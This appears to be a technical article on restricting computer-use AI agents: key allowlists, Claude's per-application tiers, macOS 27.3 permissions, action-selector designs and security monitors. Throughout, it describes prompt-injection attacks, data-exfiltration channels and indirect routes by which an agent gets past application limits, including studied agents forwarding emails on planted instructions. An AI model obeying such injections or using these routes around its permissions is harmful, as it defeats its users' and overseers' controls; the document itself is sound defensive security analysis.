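The stop key also only helps if someone is watching. If Claude selects the wrong recipient and sends a message in one quick round, pressing Esc afterwards won't recall the message. The key is more useful in a long task, such as renaming hundreds of files, where the user can stop the agent after the first few mistakes.

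### Allowlists tied to the focused application

A blocklist permits every key press it doesn't list, while an allowlist refuses them. The difference is large because a keyboard offers so many presses. A standard American keyboard has 104 keys, including two each of Shift, Ctrl, Alt and Windows. Each of the other 96 keys can be pressed with any of the 16 possible sets of these modifiers, including none, which gives 16 × 96 = 1,536 presses. Most do nothing in a given program, but whoever writes a blocklist has to find every one that should be blocked, whereas whoever writes a 20-entry allowlist has to understand only those 20.

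Because meanings change with the focus, the list should depend on the application. A company that wants its agent to edit a spreadsheet and read email, but never send it, might begin with these rules:

| Focused application | Allowed keys | Text entry |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Arrow keys, Tab, Return, Ctrl+C, Ctrl+Z | Yes |
| Mail program | Arrow keys, Page Up, Page Down | No |
| Anything else | None | No |

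To enforce these rules, the harness would need to:

1. find every key in the request, including modifiers on mouse actions and any line breaks or tabs in a typed string;
2. ask the operating system which application has the focus;
3. refuse the request unless that application's list contains the press;
4. check the focus again just before sending it.

The last check makes a mistake less likely but cannot rule one out, since a new window can still take the focus just before the keystroke arrives. For a long string, the harness could send a few characters at a time and check the focus between batches. On Wayland, according to the *libei* documentation, ordinary programs usually cannot find out which window has the focus, so the developer would need the compositor's help.

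Even an allowed key can do harm in some contexts. Return is harmless in a spreadsheet cell, but in the same application's sharing dialog it may send an invitation. A rule that allows Return based only on the application would permit both. Operating systems' accessibility interfaces can report which control has the focus, so the harness could allow Return in a cell and refuse it in a dialog. This works only if the application describes its controls correctly.

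Registered hot keys are another exception. If a background program has registered Ctrl+Z, the press goes to that program even though the spreadsheet has focus. The developer can avoid this by running the agent on a machine with few other programs and testing each allowed press there.

An update can break either kind of list. If a new version of the mail program adds a shortcut that sends a draft, a blocklist lets it through until someone adds it, while an allowlist blocks it by default. If the update instead gives Page Down a new function, the allowlist lets that through too. But this is much less common, and the developer has only a few keys to retest. An allowlist also sometimes stops the agent from doing legitimate work, such as using a shortcut that would have saved it ten clicks.

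Even with a perfect list of keys, the agent can still send mail by clicking, so the harness also has to apply each application's rules to clicks.

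## What happens when products limit actions application by application?

A product that limits an agent application by application controls which programs the agent can operate directly, but an allowed program can still change something in a forbidden one. Anthropic's screen-control software for Claude asks for approval before Claude uses each application and permits different actions in different kinds of program. Anthropic also documents effects that get past these limits. Apple is adding similar choices to macOS.

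### Claude's three tiers

The first time Claude needs an application, a prompt gives the user two options, "Allow for this session" and "Deny". It also shows how much control Claude will get. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reference page for the desktop version of Claude Code, describes three tiers:

| Tier | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | See the application in screenshots | Browsers and trading platforms |
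| Click only | Scroll and click with the mouse, without any keyboard input | Terminals and code editors |
| Full control | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Everything else |

An application's tier depends on the kind of program it is, not on what the agent could do with it, and users cannot move it to another tier. This is a problem for a company that wants its agent to read email but never send it. Once someone approves the mail program, Claude has full control of it, including the Send button. If the same mailbox is open in a browser, Claude can only look at whatever message is on the screen.

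The full-control tier covers everything except browsers, trading platforms, terminals and code editors, so it includes powerful programs such as Finder and System Settings. The prompt shows an extra warning for these two, but the user can only grant full control or refuse it. On a Mac, Claude needs approval for Finder even to click the desktop or the Dock, so a user who only wants Claude to open programs from the Dock must also give it control of the file manager.

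Approvals normally last until the session ends, but they expire after 30 minutes in coding sessions started from Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone. Users of the desktop application can also keep a list of denied applications, which the software rejects without prompting the user. The command-line version doesn't have this list yet.

### Why Claude can't type in a terminal

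Claude can still run commands under the click-only tier, because Claude Code has a separate tool for them, named Bash. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for the tiers is to steer Claude towards such tools. Claude first looks for a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Slack. It uses Bash for commands and a Chrome extension for web pages, and it controls the screen only when nothing more precise is available.

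Anthropic describes screen control as the broadest and slowest of these methods. The redirection also gives the harness better information. When Claude types a command into a terminal window, the harness receives some text and a Return keypress, perhaps in separate requests. With Bash, the harness receives the complete command and can show it to the user before running it.

The permission mode determines whether the user sees the command. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs commands. In Auto mode, it runs them with background safety checks. In Bypass permissions mode, it runs most of them without asking, and Anthropic advises using that mode only in sandboxed containers or virtual machines.

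A dedicated tool is even more useful for browsers, because a browser is one application that gives access to thousands of services. Permission to operate Chrome through the screen would cover both a weather site and a bank. Claude Code's built-in browser instead requires approval the first time Claude acts on each external site, and treats subdomains as separate sites. Classifiers also review Claude's clicks and typing on external pages in every permission mode. The built-in browser starts without the user's saved logins, so the agent has much less ambient authority. The Chrome extension shares the user's logins, which makes it more useful for personal accounts but also more dangerous.

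The tiers therefore limit only screen control, which is one of Claude's ways of acting. In a product that offered only screen control, they would prevent an agent from typing commands in a terminal or filling in forms in a browser. In Claude Code, the agent can do both with other tools, so the protection depends largely on the controls on those tools.

An agent limited to clicking may still be able to enter text in a terminal, because many terminals have menus with commands such as Paste. In its description of the click-only tier, Anthropic doesn't specify how the software handles these commands. A company that depends on this tier should test the commands in the version of the software it uses.

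### Differences between Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* is a help page about the same feature in Claude Code and in Claude Cowork, a product for general office work. Some of its details differ from those in the developer reference.

| Subject | Developer reference | Help page |
|---|---|---|
| Trading applications | View only | Blocked by default, along with cryptocurrency applications |
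| The user's other windows | Hidden while Claude works | Claude works in background windows by default on macOS 15 or later |
| Subscription plans | Pro and Max | Pro, Max and Ultra |
| Stage of development | Research preview | Beta |

The first difference matters for privacy because view-only access means the user's account balance can appear in a screenshot and enter the model's context, whereas a block should keep Claude out of the application altogether. Neither setting lets Claude place a trade by clicking in the application. A desktop user who doesn't want Claude to see the application can add it to the denied list instead of relying on the default.

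The second difference affects supervision. When Claude works in background windows, the user can do something else, and Claude generally waits if the user is typing. But a user who is busy in another window is less likely to notice a mistake in time to stop it. Claude has to ask before it takes over the full screen for the first time in a session. Users can instead choose to have Claude take over the screen. That option is also named "Full control", but it is unrelated to the tier of the same name.

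Anthropic may have updated the two pages at different times. Either way, a company should check how the installed version behaves before basing its security policy on one page.

The help page also distinguishes limits in the software from behavior that Anthropic has tried to train into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid stock trading, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces, but warns that these guardrails aren't absolute and that users should not rely on them instead of blocking sensitive applications. The software can reject a request for a blocked application regardless of how the model behaves.

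### How an allowed program affects a denied one

Blocking an application prevents Claude from interacting with it directly, but Anthropic warns on its reference page that Claude may still affect it through an allowed application. For example, according to the help page, if a user has approved an email program but not Chrome and Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but "can't stop the link from opening."

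In outline, this is what happens:

1. Claude asks to click a point in the email program. The harness allows the click because the user has approved that program.
2. The email program recognises the link and asks the operating system to open the address.
3. The operating system passes the address to the default browser.
4. The browser requests the page, using any login the user already has on that site.

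The harness checks only the first step. The other programs carry out the rest with their own permissions, as they would if a person had clicked. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Claude has permission to operate the email program and, through it, some authority over Chrome.

How much more the agent can do depends on what passes between the programs. A link carries only a web address, and Claude can't click or type in the Chrome window, so it can't fill in a bank's transfer form this way. But some addresses take effect as soon as a browser opens them, such as a link that unsubscribes the reader from a mailing list. Anthropic documents that the browser can open, but gives no test results on how much an agent could achieve this way.

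Shared files can carry much more information between applications than links can. Suppose the user has denied Claude access to a spreadsheet program, but Claude can edit the company's budget file with another program. Claude can then change the budget without using the spreadsheet program, and the user will see the new figures the next time they open the file there.

These examples show the difference between limiting what the agent can see, what it can operate and what it can affect. In the Chrome example, the first two limits hold but the third fails. Denying Claude access to Chrome therefore still gives useful protection to a user concerned about private information on its pages, but not to one who wants to prevent any web request from the machine.

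The view-only tier restricts what Claude can do in a browser window, but text in the window still enters the model's context, so a stranger's page can contain a prompt injection. If Claude followed the injection, it could act in an approved email program, where it has full control. Claude could also read a figure from a view-only trading platform and type it into a message. Hiding the window from Claude largely prevents both problems.

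Limits on individual applications work much better against accidents. A misplaced click can't land in a hidden window, and an agent that has lost track of its task can't type in an application nobody approved. Indirect routes matter less with accidents, although the agent may still click the wrong link.

### The new permissions in macOS 27.3

Anthropic's tiers work only if Anthropic's software enforces them correctly, and they don't apply to other companies' agents. An operating system can limit many agents at once. In October 2026, Apple announced that granting an application Full Disk Access would require "very explicit user action" (Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*). Full Disk Access covers nearly everything a user stores on a Mac, including emails, messages and browsing history. Apple cited the growing abilities of AI agents as a reason for the change.

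The new controls arrived in the second beta of macOS 27.3 on November 16. They also changed a second permission, Device Control and Data Access. In macOS 27.2, this was a single switch that let an application send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other application, according to Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. Apple's notice to developers, which Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, reproduces, splits it in two:

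- Accessibility is for assistive technologies, such as screen readers and voice control.
- System & App Protection Override is for other programs that control applications or automate tasks, which includes most computer-use agents.

The second permission lets the user choose which applications a program may control. For example, an agent could have access to Mail but not to Messages. The user can also require the program to ask every time it needs access. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one application is controlling another.

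Users can still grant a program complete control. Apple warns on its support page that a program with this access can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke (quoted in Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

Full Disk Access now also has a narrower option. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the second beta, where the default button lets the user choose particular folders. To grant access to everything, the user has to click a red OK button for each type of data, then turn on the permission, enter a password and confirm once more.

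In that beta, an application could not tell macOS which folders it needed, so its developer had to explain to users where to find the setting and what to choose. The third beta removed at least part of this problem with Private Folders, which lets an application request particular sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompts show how many emails or messages the application could reach (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). A prompt like "This app can read 40,000 emails" gives the user a much clearer idea of the risk than a folder name would.

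On December 7, Apple gave developers a release candidate of macOS 27.3 but had not yet released the update to the public. The release candidate will become the final version if nobody finds further bugs, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026).

### Exemptions and old permissions

Some programs need broad access to do their job. A blind person's screen reader has to work in every application, and a backup program has to copy every file. Developers of such software can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special right for a particular application. If Apple grants one, the application's new users get the same experience as before macOS 27.3. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that Apple also lets known applications of these kinds keep their existing behaviour for now,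 even without an entitlement.

The exemptions spare disabled users a long series of warnings, but Apple has to decide which programs qualify and check that they are genuine. The 2018 flaw in macOS Mojave came from a faulty check on exempt applications.

A larger gap, at least at first, is that existing permissions stay in effect. An agent with full control of a Mac under macOS 27.2 keeps it after the update. A user who wants to restrict that agent to two applications will probably have to remove the old permission and grant a new one. Early adopters, who may have given their agents the most access, get no extra protection unless they do this.

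Apple's own assistant, Siri, is another exception. Viticci points out that it has access comparable to Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same prompts or appear in the same settings. He has some sympathy with the argument that this is convenient for Apple, which competes with other agent makers. So the list in System Settings doesn't show users every agent that can read their files.

The new permissions don't limit what a program does inside an application it may control. If the company lets its agent control Mail, the agent can click Send. It may suit the company better to give the agent access to the folder where messages are stored, without permission to control Mail. The agent could then read the messages but couldn't press Send in Mail. It could still send text over its own internet connection, so the company would have to restrict that too. Tsai blocks network access for most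 of his applications for a similar reason. He also notes that Apple offers no read-only option, so permission to read a folder includes permission to change or delete its contents.

### Approvals in Copilot and Codex

Anthropic's competitors also ask for permission, but they describe fewer limits within an approved application. GitHub (2026) introduced computer use in its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows in October 2026. The user must approve an application before Copilot can control it, and can choose to always allow it. Users can review or reset these approvals, and organisations can disable the feature.

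GitHub doesn't mention different tiers for different kinds of application in its announcement. In its demonstration, Copilot works through an expense report in Safari. Claude could not do this task through its screen control, which only lets it view browsers such as Safari.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs the Mac's Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions before it can operate applications. OpenAI warns that computer use can affect applications and the system outside the user's project workspace, so a developer who gives the agent a folder can't assume its clicks will affect only that folder.

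| | Claude Code desktop | GitHub Copilot | macOS 27.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limit | Anthropic's software | GitHub's software | The operating system |
| Longest approval | One session, or 30 minutes with Dispatch | Until the user resets it | Until the user removes it |
| Limits inside an approved application | Three fixed tiers | None in the announcement | None |

A standing approval saves time but can outlast the reason for it. Suppose a user lets Copilot control a mail program in October to sort invoices. If the approval is still in place in December, an instruction injected during an unrelated spreadsheet task could make Copilot use the mail program without asking the user again. If approvals lasted only one session, the user would have to agree again and could question why a spreadsheet task needs email.

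All these products can work in the user's own desktop session, so their makers have to separate the agent from the user's applications one by one. Another design would give the agent its own account and session. Ordinary access lists grant or deny access by account, so the operating system could then keep the agent out of the payroll file whichever application it used. A link in an email would open in a browser without the user's logins. But the user would have to share files with the agent and sign it in to any service it needed, and each of those steps would give the agent back some of the user's authority.

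### The burden of permission prompts

Users are interrupted more often when approvals expire sooner. Suppose an agent uses five applications throughout a four-hour job. If approvals last for the session, the user answers at most five prompts, and perhaps fewer because Claude can request several applications together. If approvals expire every 30 minutes, the user may answer 5 × 8 = 40. With standing approvals, the user answers five prompts for the first job and none for the next. More prompts do not necessarily make the agent safer, because people who see many prompts may stop reading them.

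The burden also falls on software unrelated to AI. Wojciech Kulik, a developer whom Tsai quotes, counts nine clicks to grant the control permission in macOS 27.3 and says some of the information in the dialog is false. Another developer complains that it makes remote desktop programs look like malware. Many ordinary programs also use Full Disk Access. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found that he had granted it to application launchers, a newsreader and a football game.

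The clipboard manager Maccy needs much less access than the permission gives it. Its developer explains that it uses the permission only to simulate Command+V, because macOS gives programs no other way to paste. Yet it has to request the same broad permission as a program that operates whole applications. If the permission covered only that key combination, Maccy couldn't use it to click buttons or type messages of its own, though it could still do harm by pasting a command into a terminal.

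Prompts also make it hard to leave an agent unattended. The developer Peter Steinberger complains that he can't let an agent build iPhone applications by itself on a Mac with no data to protect. The warnings concern the user's private data, so running an agent on a separate, nearly empty computer removes much of the danger, but the user still has to deal with the prompts.

The menu bar indicator interrupts less than a prompt does, but people may stop noticing it if it is always on. The writer John Gruber runs several trusted utilities that control other applications, so his indicator never turns off, and he expects that he will miss a program that misuses its access as a result. Pogorelec reports that several early testers complained on Reddit that they couldn't dismiss the indicator, and that one asked for an option to hide it. An indicator that appeared only when a program began to control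 an application for the first time would be easier to notice.

Viticci thinks the new choices could increase the use of agents, because people who don't trust a company with their whole Mac can now give its agent access to just a few folders. All of these are opinions about beta versions, and they don't show how many users will choose the narrower options or click through to full access.

The prompts are most useful when a job needs only a few applications with limited access. A user who wants an agent to retouch photographs can approve one image editor and keep the agent out of the mail program, Finder and System Settings. An agent that organises business trips needs email, a calendar and a browser, which together let it send messages, make commitments and spend money. Its user has to answer more prompts, and approving those three applications grants most of the access that could cause serious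 harm.

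## When does a narrow set of actions give a real bound?

A narrow set of actions gives a strict bound when the agent can't use anything in its environment to do what the removed actions did. This is rare on an ordinary desktop, so the designs that achieve a strict bound restrict the agent's environment as well as its actions.

### An agent that can only look

A developer can build a view-only agent from Anthropic's toolset by withholding 13 of its 17 tools and keeping `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position` and `wait`. The developer has to withhold `mouse_move` as well as the clicks, because resting the pointer on an item can open a preview or a menu.

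If the set of allowed actions leaves out clicks and keystrokes, none reach the machine through the harness, whatever the model requests. This assumes that the harness itself refuses them and that the agent has no other tool, such as a command line.

The agent can still disclose what it sees if it has any output channel. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) lists several ways an agent misled by an attacker can leak data. The text of a reply is enough if the attacker can read it. A reply can also contain a link that sends the data out when the user clicks it. If the chat window loads images automatically, the address of an image can carry data to an outside server without a click.

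Even a search tool can send data out. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) describes an experiment in which hidden text on a web page led an agent to put confidential company information into the address of its next request, which went to the attacker's server.

A developer can limit how much information an agent can leak by fixing its possible replies. Suppose an agent looks at a factory's control panel once a minute and may answer only "normal" or "call the engineer". Each answer carries at most one bit, so leaking a 14-character password of about 88 bits would take nearly an hour and a half and produce dozens of false alarms. Someone outside would have to see the answers too. But the agent can still do serious harm with one wrong answer, such as reporting "normal" during a fire.

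### A single program on a locked machine

A kiosk is a computer locked to one program, such as a ticket machine. Suppose a warehouse runs its stock-counting program this way and gives an agent every mouse and keyboard action. The agent can then do only what the program can do, including through other systems connected to it. Withholding individual keys restricts the agent little further, because the limit comes from locking the computer to one program.

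The bound depends on several details of the setup:

- The program must have no dialogs for opening or saving files. On Windows, such a dialog also lets the user rename and delete files.
- It must have no links that open a browser, including those in help pages and licence notices.
- If the program crashes, the machine must restart it without showing the desktop.
- System shortcuts and other programs' hot keys must not work.
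- The program's account should have access only to the stock database, in case one of the other conditions fails.

The warehouse has to check these conditions again after every update, which might add a "Visit our website" button.

The agent can still set every stock count to zero within the bound. If a purchasing system reads those counts and orders replacements automatically, the agent can also make the company spend money, even though its own program has no payment function.

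### A browser agent confined to the page

Google's sample browser harness sends clicks and keystrokes to the web page through Playwright, a library for automating browsers, and its screenshots show only the page. The agent therefore can't directly operate the browser's own menus and settings. It could if the harness sent the same input to the whole desktop. The sample also starts a fresh browser without the user's logins.

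A developer who wants to confine the agent to page content also has to disable downloads and extensions, and block addresses that open local files, because the sample code passes any address in a `navigate` request to the browser without checking it. With these changes, the agent can't read the machine's files or run its other programs, as long as the browser has no flaw that lets a page break out of it.

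The security of web accounts is a separate matter. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, planted instructions in web content and tested nine kinds of harm on four browser agents, with success rates of 80 to 100%. They distinguish three types of agent by what each can reach:

| Type of agent | User's existing logins | Local files |
|---|---|---|
| Extension in the user's browser | Yes | Depends on permissions |
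| New browser on the user's machine | No | Yes |
| Isolated remote browser | No, though some keep logins made in earlier sessions | No |

One attack turned on the user's camera or microphone, but it affected only extensions, and only on sites where the user had already allowed access. Theft of personal information also affected remote agents that stayed logged in between sessions. Isolation therefore protected the machine but did little to protect accounts the agent was logged in to.

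An agent that can use webmail can send and delete messages without leaving the page. A tighter limit would depend on the agent's task. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe such a limit for an agent that has to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a service for software projects. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but cannot access anything else in GitLab or the browser session. Clicks and keystrokes are too low-level for such a rule, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that policies written at that level become brittle.

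### A fixed menu of actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a stricter design called the action-selector pattern. A customer-service agent built this way might have three actions: retrieve a link to the customer's last order, direct the customer to the password settings, or direct them to the payment settings. It works as follows:

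1. The customer writes a request in ordinary language.
2. The model translates it into one or more actions from the menu. An action may be a template with blanks for the model to fill in, such as an order number.
3. Ordinary code runs the action. It can first check the values, for example that the order belongs to this customer.
4. The customer receives the result, but the model does not.

The last step makes the agent immune to instructions planted in the data. If a stranger hides a command in a product description, the model never reads it, so it can't affect the model's choice.

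A short list of allowed actions doesn't give this protection by itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using only `find` and `mv`, the commands for finding and moving files. If the assistant reads their output, a planted instruction could still lead it to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

An action selector can cause only the effects of the actions on its menu, with values that pass the checks. A developer can examine a dozen such actions one by one, but not every possible click on a desktop. However, the actions must be safe in any order and with any permitted values, and the code behind them must work correctly.

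The model can still choose the wrong action, and a customer might paste in a stranger's text that contains an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the customer's message from the model's context before the model writes any reply, so that the injection can't affect the wording.

The pattern makes the agent much less flexible. The agent can't look up flight prices and then book the cheapest flight, because the model would have to see the prices. For the file assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that the pattern shifts most of the work to whoever writes the commands and loses most of the benefit of a language model's flexible search.

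A fixed menu of actions also works better for an agent with a fixed job than for a general assistant. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a general assistant that needs a function for sending money so that it can make refunds. The same function would allow theft while the assistant is summarising an inbox.

### Excluding functions in Google's tool

Google's `excluded_predefined_functions` parameter also reduces the number of functions a model can call, but it provides much weaker protection than an action selector. After each action, the harness sends the model a new screenshot, so text planted on the screen can still influence what it does next. In addition, most of the remaining functions are clicks and keystrokes, which have no fixed effect.

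In one of Google's examples, a user asks a phone agent to click a submit button, but the developer has excluded `click` and added a custom function, `yield_to_user`, that hands control to a person. The agent still has the other nine predefined phone functions, including `press_key` and `type`. `type` can press Enter after the text, which submits many forms. Excluding `click` may encourage the model to ask for help, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will submit the form.

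The sample harness code also never checks a requested function against the exclusion list. Its handler for `type` clicks on the page before typing if the request includes coordinates, although Google's current function list gives `type` no coordinates. A developer who adapts this code should make the harness reject excluded functions and unexpected parameters, so that the limit doesn't depend on what the model requests.

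Developers also exclude functions for reasons unrelated to security. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) describes a test on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that requires agents to stay on a given website. The company excluded `search` and `navigate` to follow that rule, and the agent completed 69.0% of the tasks. Without a matching run that included them, the result doesn't show how much the exclusion affected the score.

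### Copying invoice totals

Suppose an agent must copy the totals from supplier invoices into an accounting form, where a person later reviews them. It needs five actions from Anthropic's toolset: `screenshot`, `zoom` and `scroll` to read the invoices, `left_click` to choose a field or button, and `type` to enter the amount. The developer can withhold the other 12.

On an ordinary desktop, those five actions are enough for the agent to click Pay, write and send an email, or click Delete. It may also be able to press Return by including a line break in the text it types.

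The developer can narrow the design further. The harness could accept clicks only on the total field, Save Draft and Next Invoice, just as OpenAI's parcel-page program accepts clicks only on chosen controls. It could also limit text input to digits and a decimal point.

A stricter version replaces the mouse and keyboard with a single action, `enter_total`, which takes an invoice number and an amount. A pure action selector couldn't do this job, because a model has to read the invoices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a suitable alternative, in which an isolated model with no tools reads one document. Ordinary code then checks that the model's output is in a safe form, such as a number, before passing it on.

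| Effect | Five basic actions on a desktop | Three click areas, digits only | One checked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Click Pay | Not directly, but someone may later approve a false total | The same, up to the limit the code allows |
| Sending | Write and send an email | Not directly, but the digits could carry a code to anyone who sees the totals | The same, but the model has seen only one invoice |
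| Deleting | Click Delete | Replace a total that someone has already entered | None, if the action refuses to overwrite |

The remaining harm depends largely on how the code checks the amount. If the code accepts any total up to $5,000, a malicious invoice for $480 could lead the model to enter $5,000. If the code instead requires the total to be within 2% of the purchase order, the model can exceed a $480 order by at most $9.60. This limit holds only if the purchase orders come from a source that neither the agent nor the supplier can change.

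A dishonest supplier could also print a higher total on the invoice without prompt injection, so the company needs the purchase-order check even if a person enters the totals.

The stricter version also does less. It can't ask a supplier about an unclear invoice, correct a wrong address or handle a bill that has no purchase order, so a person has to deal with those cases.

### What narrowing costs

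Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, measured how much different restrictions hindered an agent on 20 tasks with files and email. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model, and worked through commands instead of the screen. The results are averages over five trials.

| Restriction | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 |
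| No changes to any data | 0.0 |
| Rules written for each task | 12.0 |

The agent scored zero under the ban on changes because every task required it to write something, so the result is little evidence about jobs that only involve reading. The ban on deletion reduced task completion much less, but it didn't stop the agent from forwarding security emails when it followed instructions in a planted message. A model given only trusted information wrote the task-specific rules, which listed the permitted commands and values. These rules blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails, and the agent completed almost as many tasks under them as under the ban on deletion.

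How much a defence reduces task success varies greatly between benchmarks. *PACE* (2026) tested a defence with several components on tool-using agents. Task success fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on the AgentDyn benchmark but stayed at 83.3% on WASP. One component, which confines the paths an agent can take, reduced success on AgentDyn to zero when used alone. Adding checks on capabilities and effects recovered part of the loss.

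Blocking one precisely identified action doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compared 24 pairs of runs with and without such a block. With the block, the benchmark score improved in 12 pairs. Both runs succeeded in nine pairs and both failed in three. The score could improve because the unauthorised action had itself spoiled the result. In one pair, the block stopped an agent from forwarding a private birthday invitation to the wrong person. But the researchers knew exactly which action to block, which a developer usually doesn't.

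*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested a restriction on agents that use the screen. One model writes a complete plan before seeing the screen, including alternative steps for what might appear. Another model then looks at the screen to answer questions written into the plan, such as where a button is, but can't add new steps. Of 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction, the restricted agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The quality of the planning model mattered most, so the restriction may reduce performance less as models improve.

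Attackers could still exploit steps already in the plan. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dealing with such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

### Slower and noisier routes

A restriction that leaves another route open can still help a defender. Take the 40-character email that needs seven actions with `type` and 46 without it. If the agent never corrects a mistake and each action succeeds independently, the chance of completing the email is as follows:

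| Success rate per action | With `type` | Without `type` |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 9% |
| 99% | 93% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |

Real agents often notice and correct their mistakes, so they would probably do better than the table shows. The benefit also fades as models improve, because at 99.9% accuracy the longer route is almost as reliable as the short one.

An attack is also harder if it has to deceive the agent several times. Foerster and colleagues judge that imitating a common item such as a cookie notice may take one deception, while misdirecting a bank transfer could take several coordinated ones that fit the agent's plan. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend several layers of fixed limits, partly because each layer adds to the attacker's work.

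An odd series of clicks is easiest to spot in the log of a narrow job, such as one that normally takes about four actions per invoice. A request for a withheld action is also a useful warning, although a model may sometimes make one by mistake. The harness could pause the agent after either signal and have a person look.

An automatic check might stop an agent halfway through an email that takes 46 actions, but it can't interrupt a payment partway when the payment takes one ordinary click.

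## Can a checker tell what a click or a plan will do?

A checker can often work out what a click will do if it can identify the screen element under the pointer and knows what the user asked for. But current methods all make mistakes or depend on someone having described the screen or application correctly. Clicks and keystrokes have no fixed effect, unlike the items on an action selector's menu, so a semantic control has to work out what each one means.

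### The semantic gap

The harness receives the same request whether a left click at (512, 742) opens a menu or confirms a bank transfer. Security researchers call this a semantic gap, meaning that the software enforcing a rule lacks the information the rule depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules about clicks are brittle, while rules about meaning are hard to apply to individual clicks. For example, the harness can't determine which clicks to refuse from the rule "Never send confidential data".

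To connect the two, a checker needs four kinds of information:

| Information | Where the checker can get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control that will receive the input | The accessibility interface, the structure of a web page, or a model that reads the screenshot | The program labels its controls badly or not at all |
| The state of the application, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer | The application, the operating system or the screenshot | The details are on another screen or have changed |
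| The user's intent | The user's request and later approvals | The request is vague |
| The earlier steps | The harness's log | The log contains coordinates but not what was there |

Even with all these sources, Chen and colleagues warn, relevant state can be hidden, delayed or already out of date.

A control's label is also only a hint about its effect. Suppose the company that wants its agent to read email but never send it uses a checker that refuses any click on a button labelled "Send". The agent could still accept a meeting invitation, which sends a reply, or add a rule in the mail settings that forwards every new message. The forwarding rule sends nothing until the next message arrives, perhaps hours after the click. To catch these cases, the checker needs information about what the mail program does with each click. A mail server can refuse the agent's outgoing messages without any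 information about the clicks.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a checker that understood every step perfectly could enforce only some kinds of policy. Fred Schneider worked out which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. The monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or what it would have done with different input. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if:

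- the policy judges each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other runs;
- a run that has broken the policy can't make up for it later;
- every run that breaks the policy does so at some definite step.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. A cap on the number of actions is also a safety property. A requirement that the agent eventually file a report is not, because an agent that hasn't filed it yet might still do so.

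Information flow is harder to check because it requires comparing runs. Suppose an agent that manages an online shop changes a product's title. The user may have asked for this, or a customer's review may have contained a planted instruction. If the user's request allows either a new title or a new description, the log could look the same in both cases. Finding out whether the review influenced the choice would require running the agent again with a different review to see whether it still changed the title, which a monitor that watches a single run can't do.

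The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all changes after the agent has read any review. But that would also stop the agent from doing legitimate work based on reviews. The alternative is to build the agent so that the review never reaches the model that chooses the action.

### Writing policies before the agent runs

CSAgent, the system that Gong and colleagues built, is a monitor with detailed rules about context. It treats a command, a call to a programming interface and a click on a control as the same kind of thing, a function of an application. Developers can write its policies by hand or generate them with a language model before they release the application:

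1. For commands and programming interfaces, the model reads the documentation. Graphical applications rarely document what each button does, so the model searches the source code for event handlers, the pieces of code that run when someone uses a control. Another tool then traces which functions each handler calls.
2. The model sorts the functions by risk. Reading the system time is always allowed, resetting the system always needs the user's approval, and sending an email depends on the context.
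3. For each function that depends on context, the model predicts why a user might want it and writes rules for each purpose.
4. Developers can review the policies and revise them after updates or reports of errors.

For example, CSAgent's rules for deleting a file depend on what the user is trying to do. If the user asked to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asked to delete a particular file, the request must mention that file and the system must not need it. If the user asked to tidy up duplicates, CSAgent must verify that the file is a duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup must exist before the agent deletes files in bulk.

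When a user gives the agent a task, a language model works out which of the predicted purposes apply while the agent begins to plan. CSAgent then checks each action. For a command, it finds the policy by the command's name. For a click, it reads the screen's list of controls, finds the one at the requested coordinates and looks up its function. CSAgent allows the action only if every rule for the user's purpose holds. Otherwise, it asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what was wrong.

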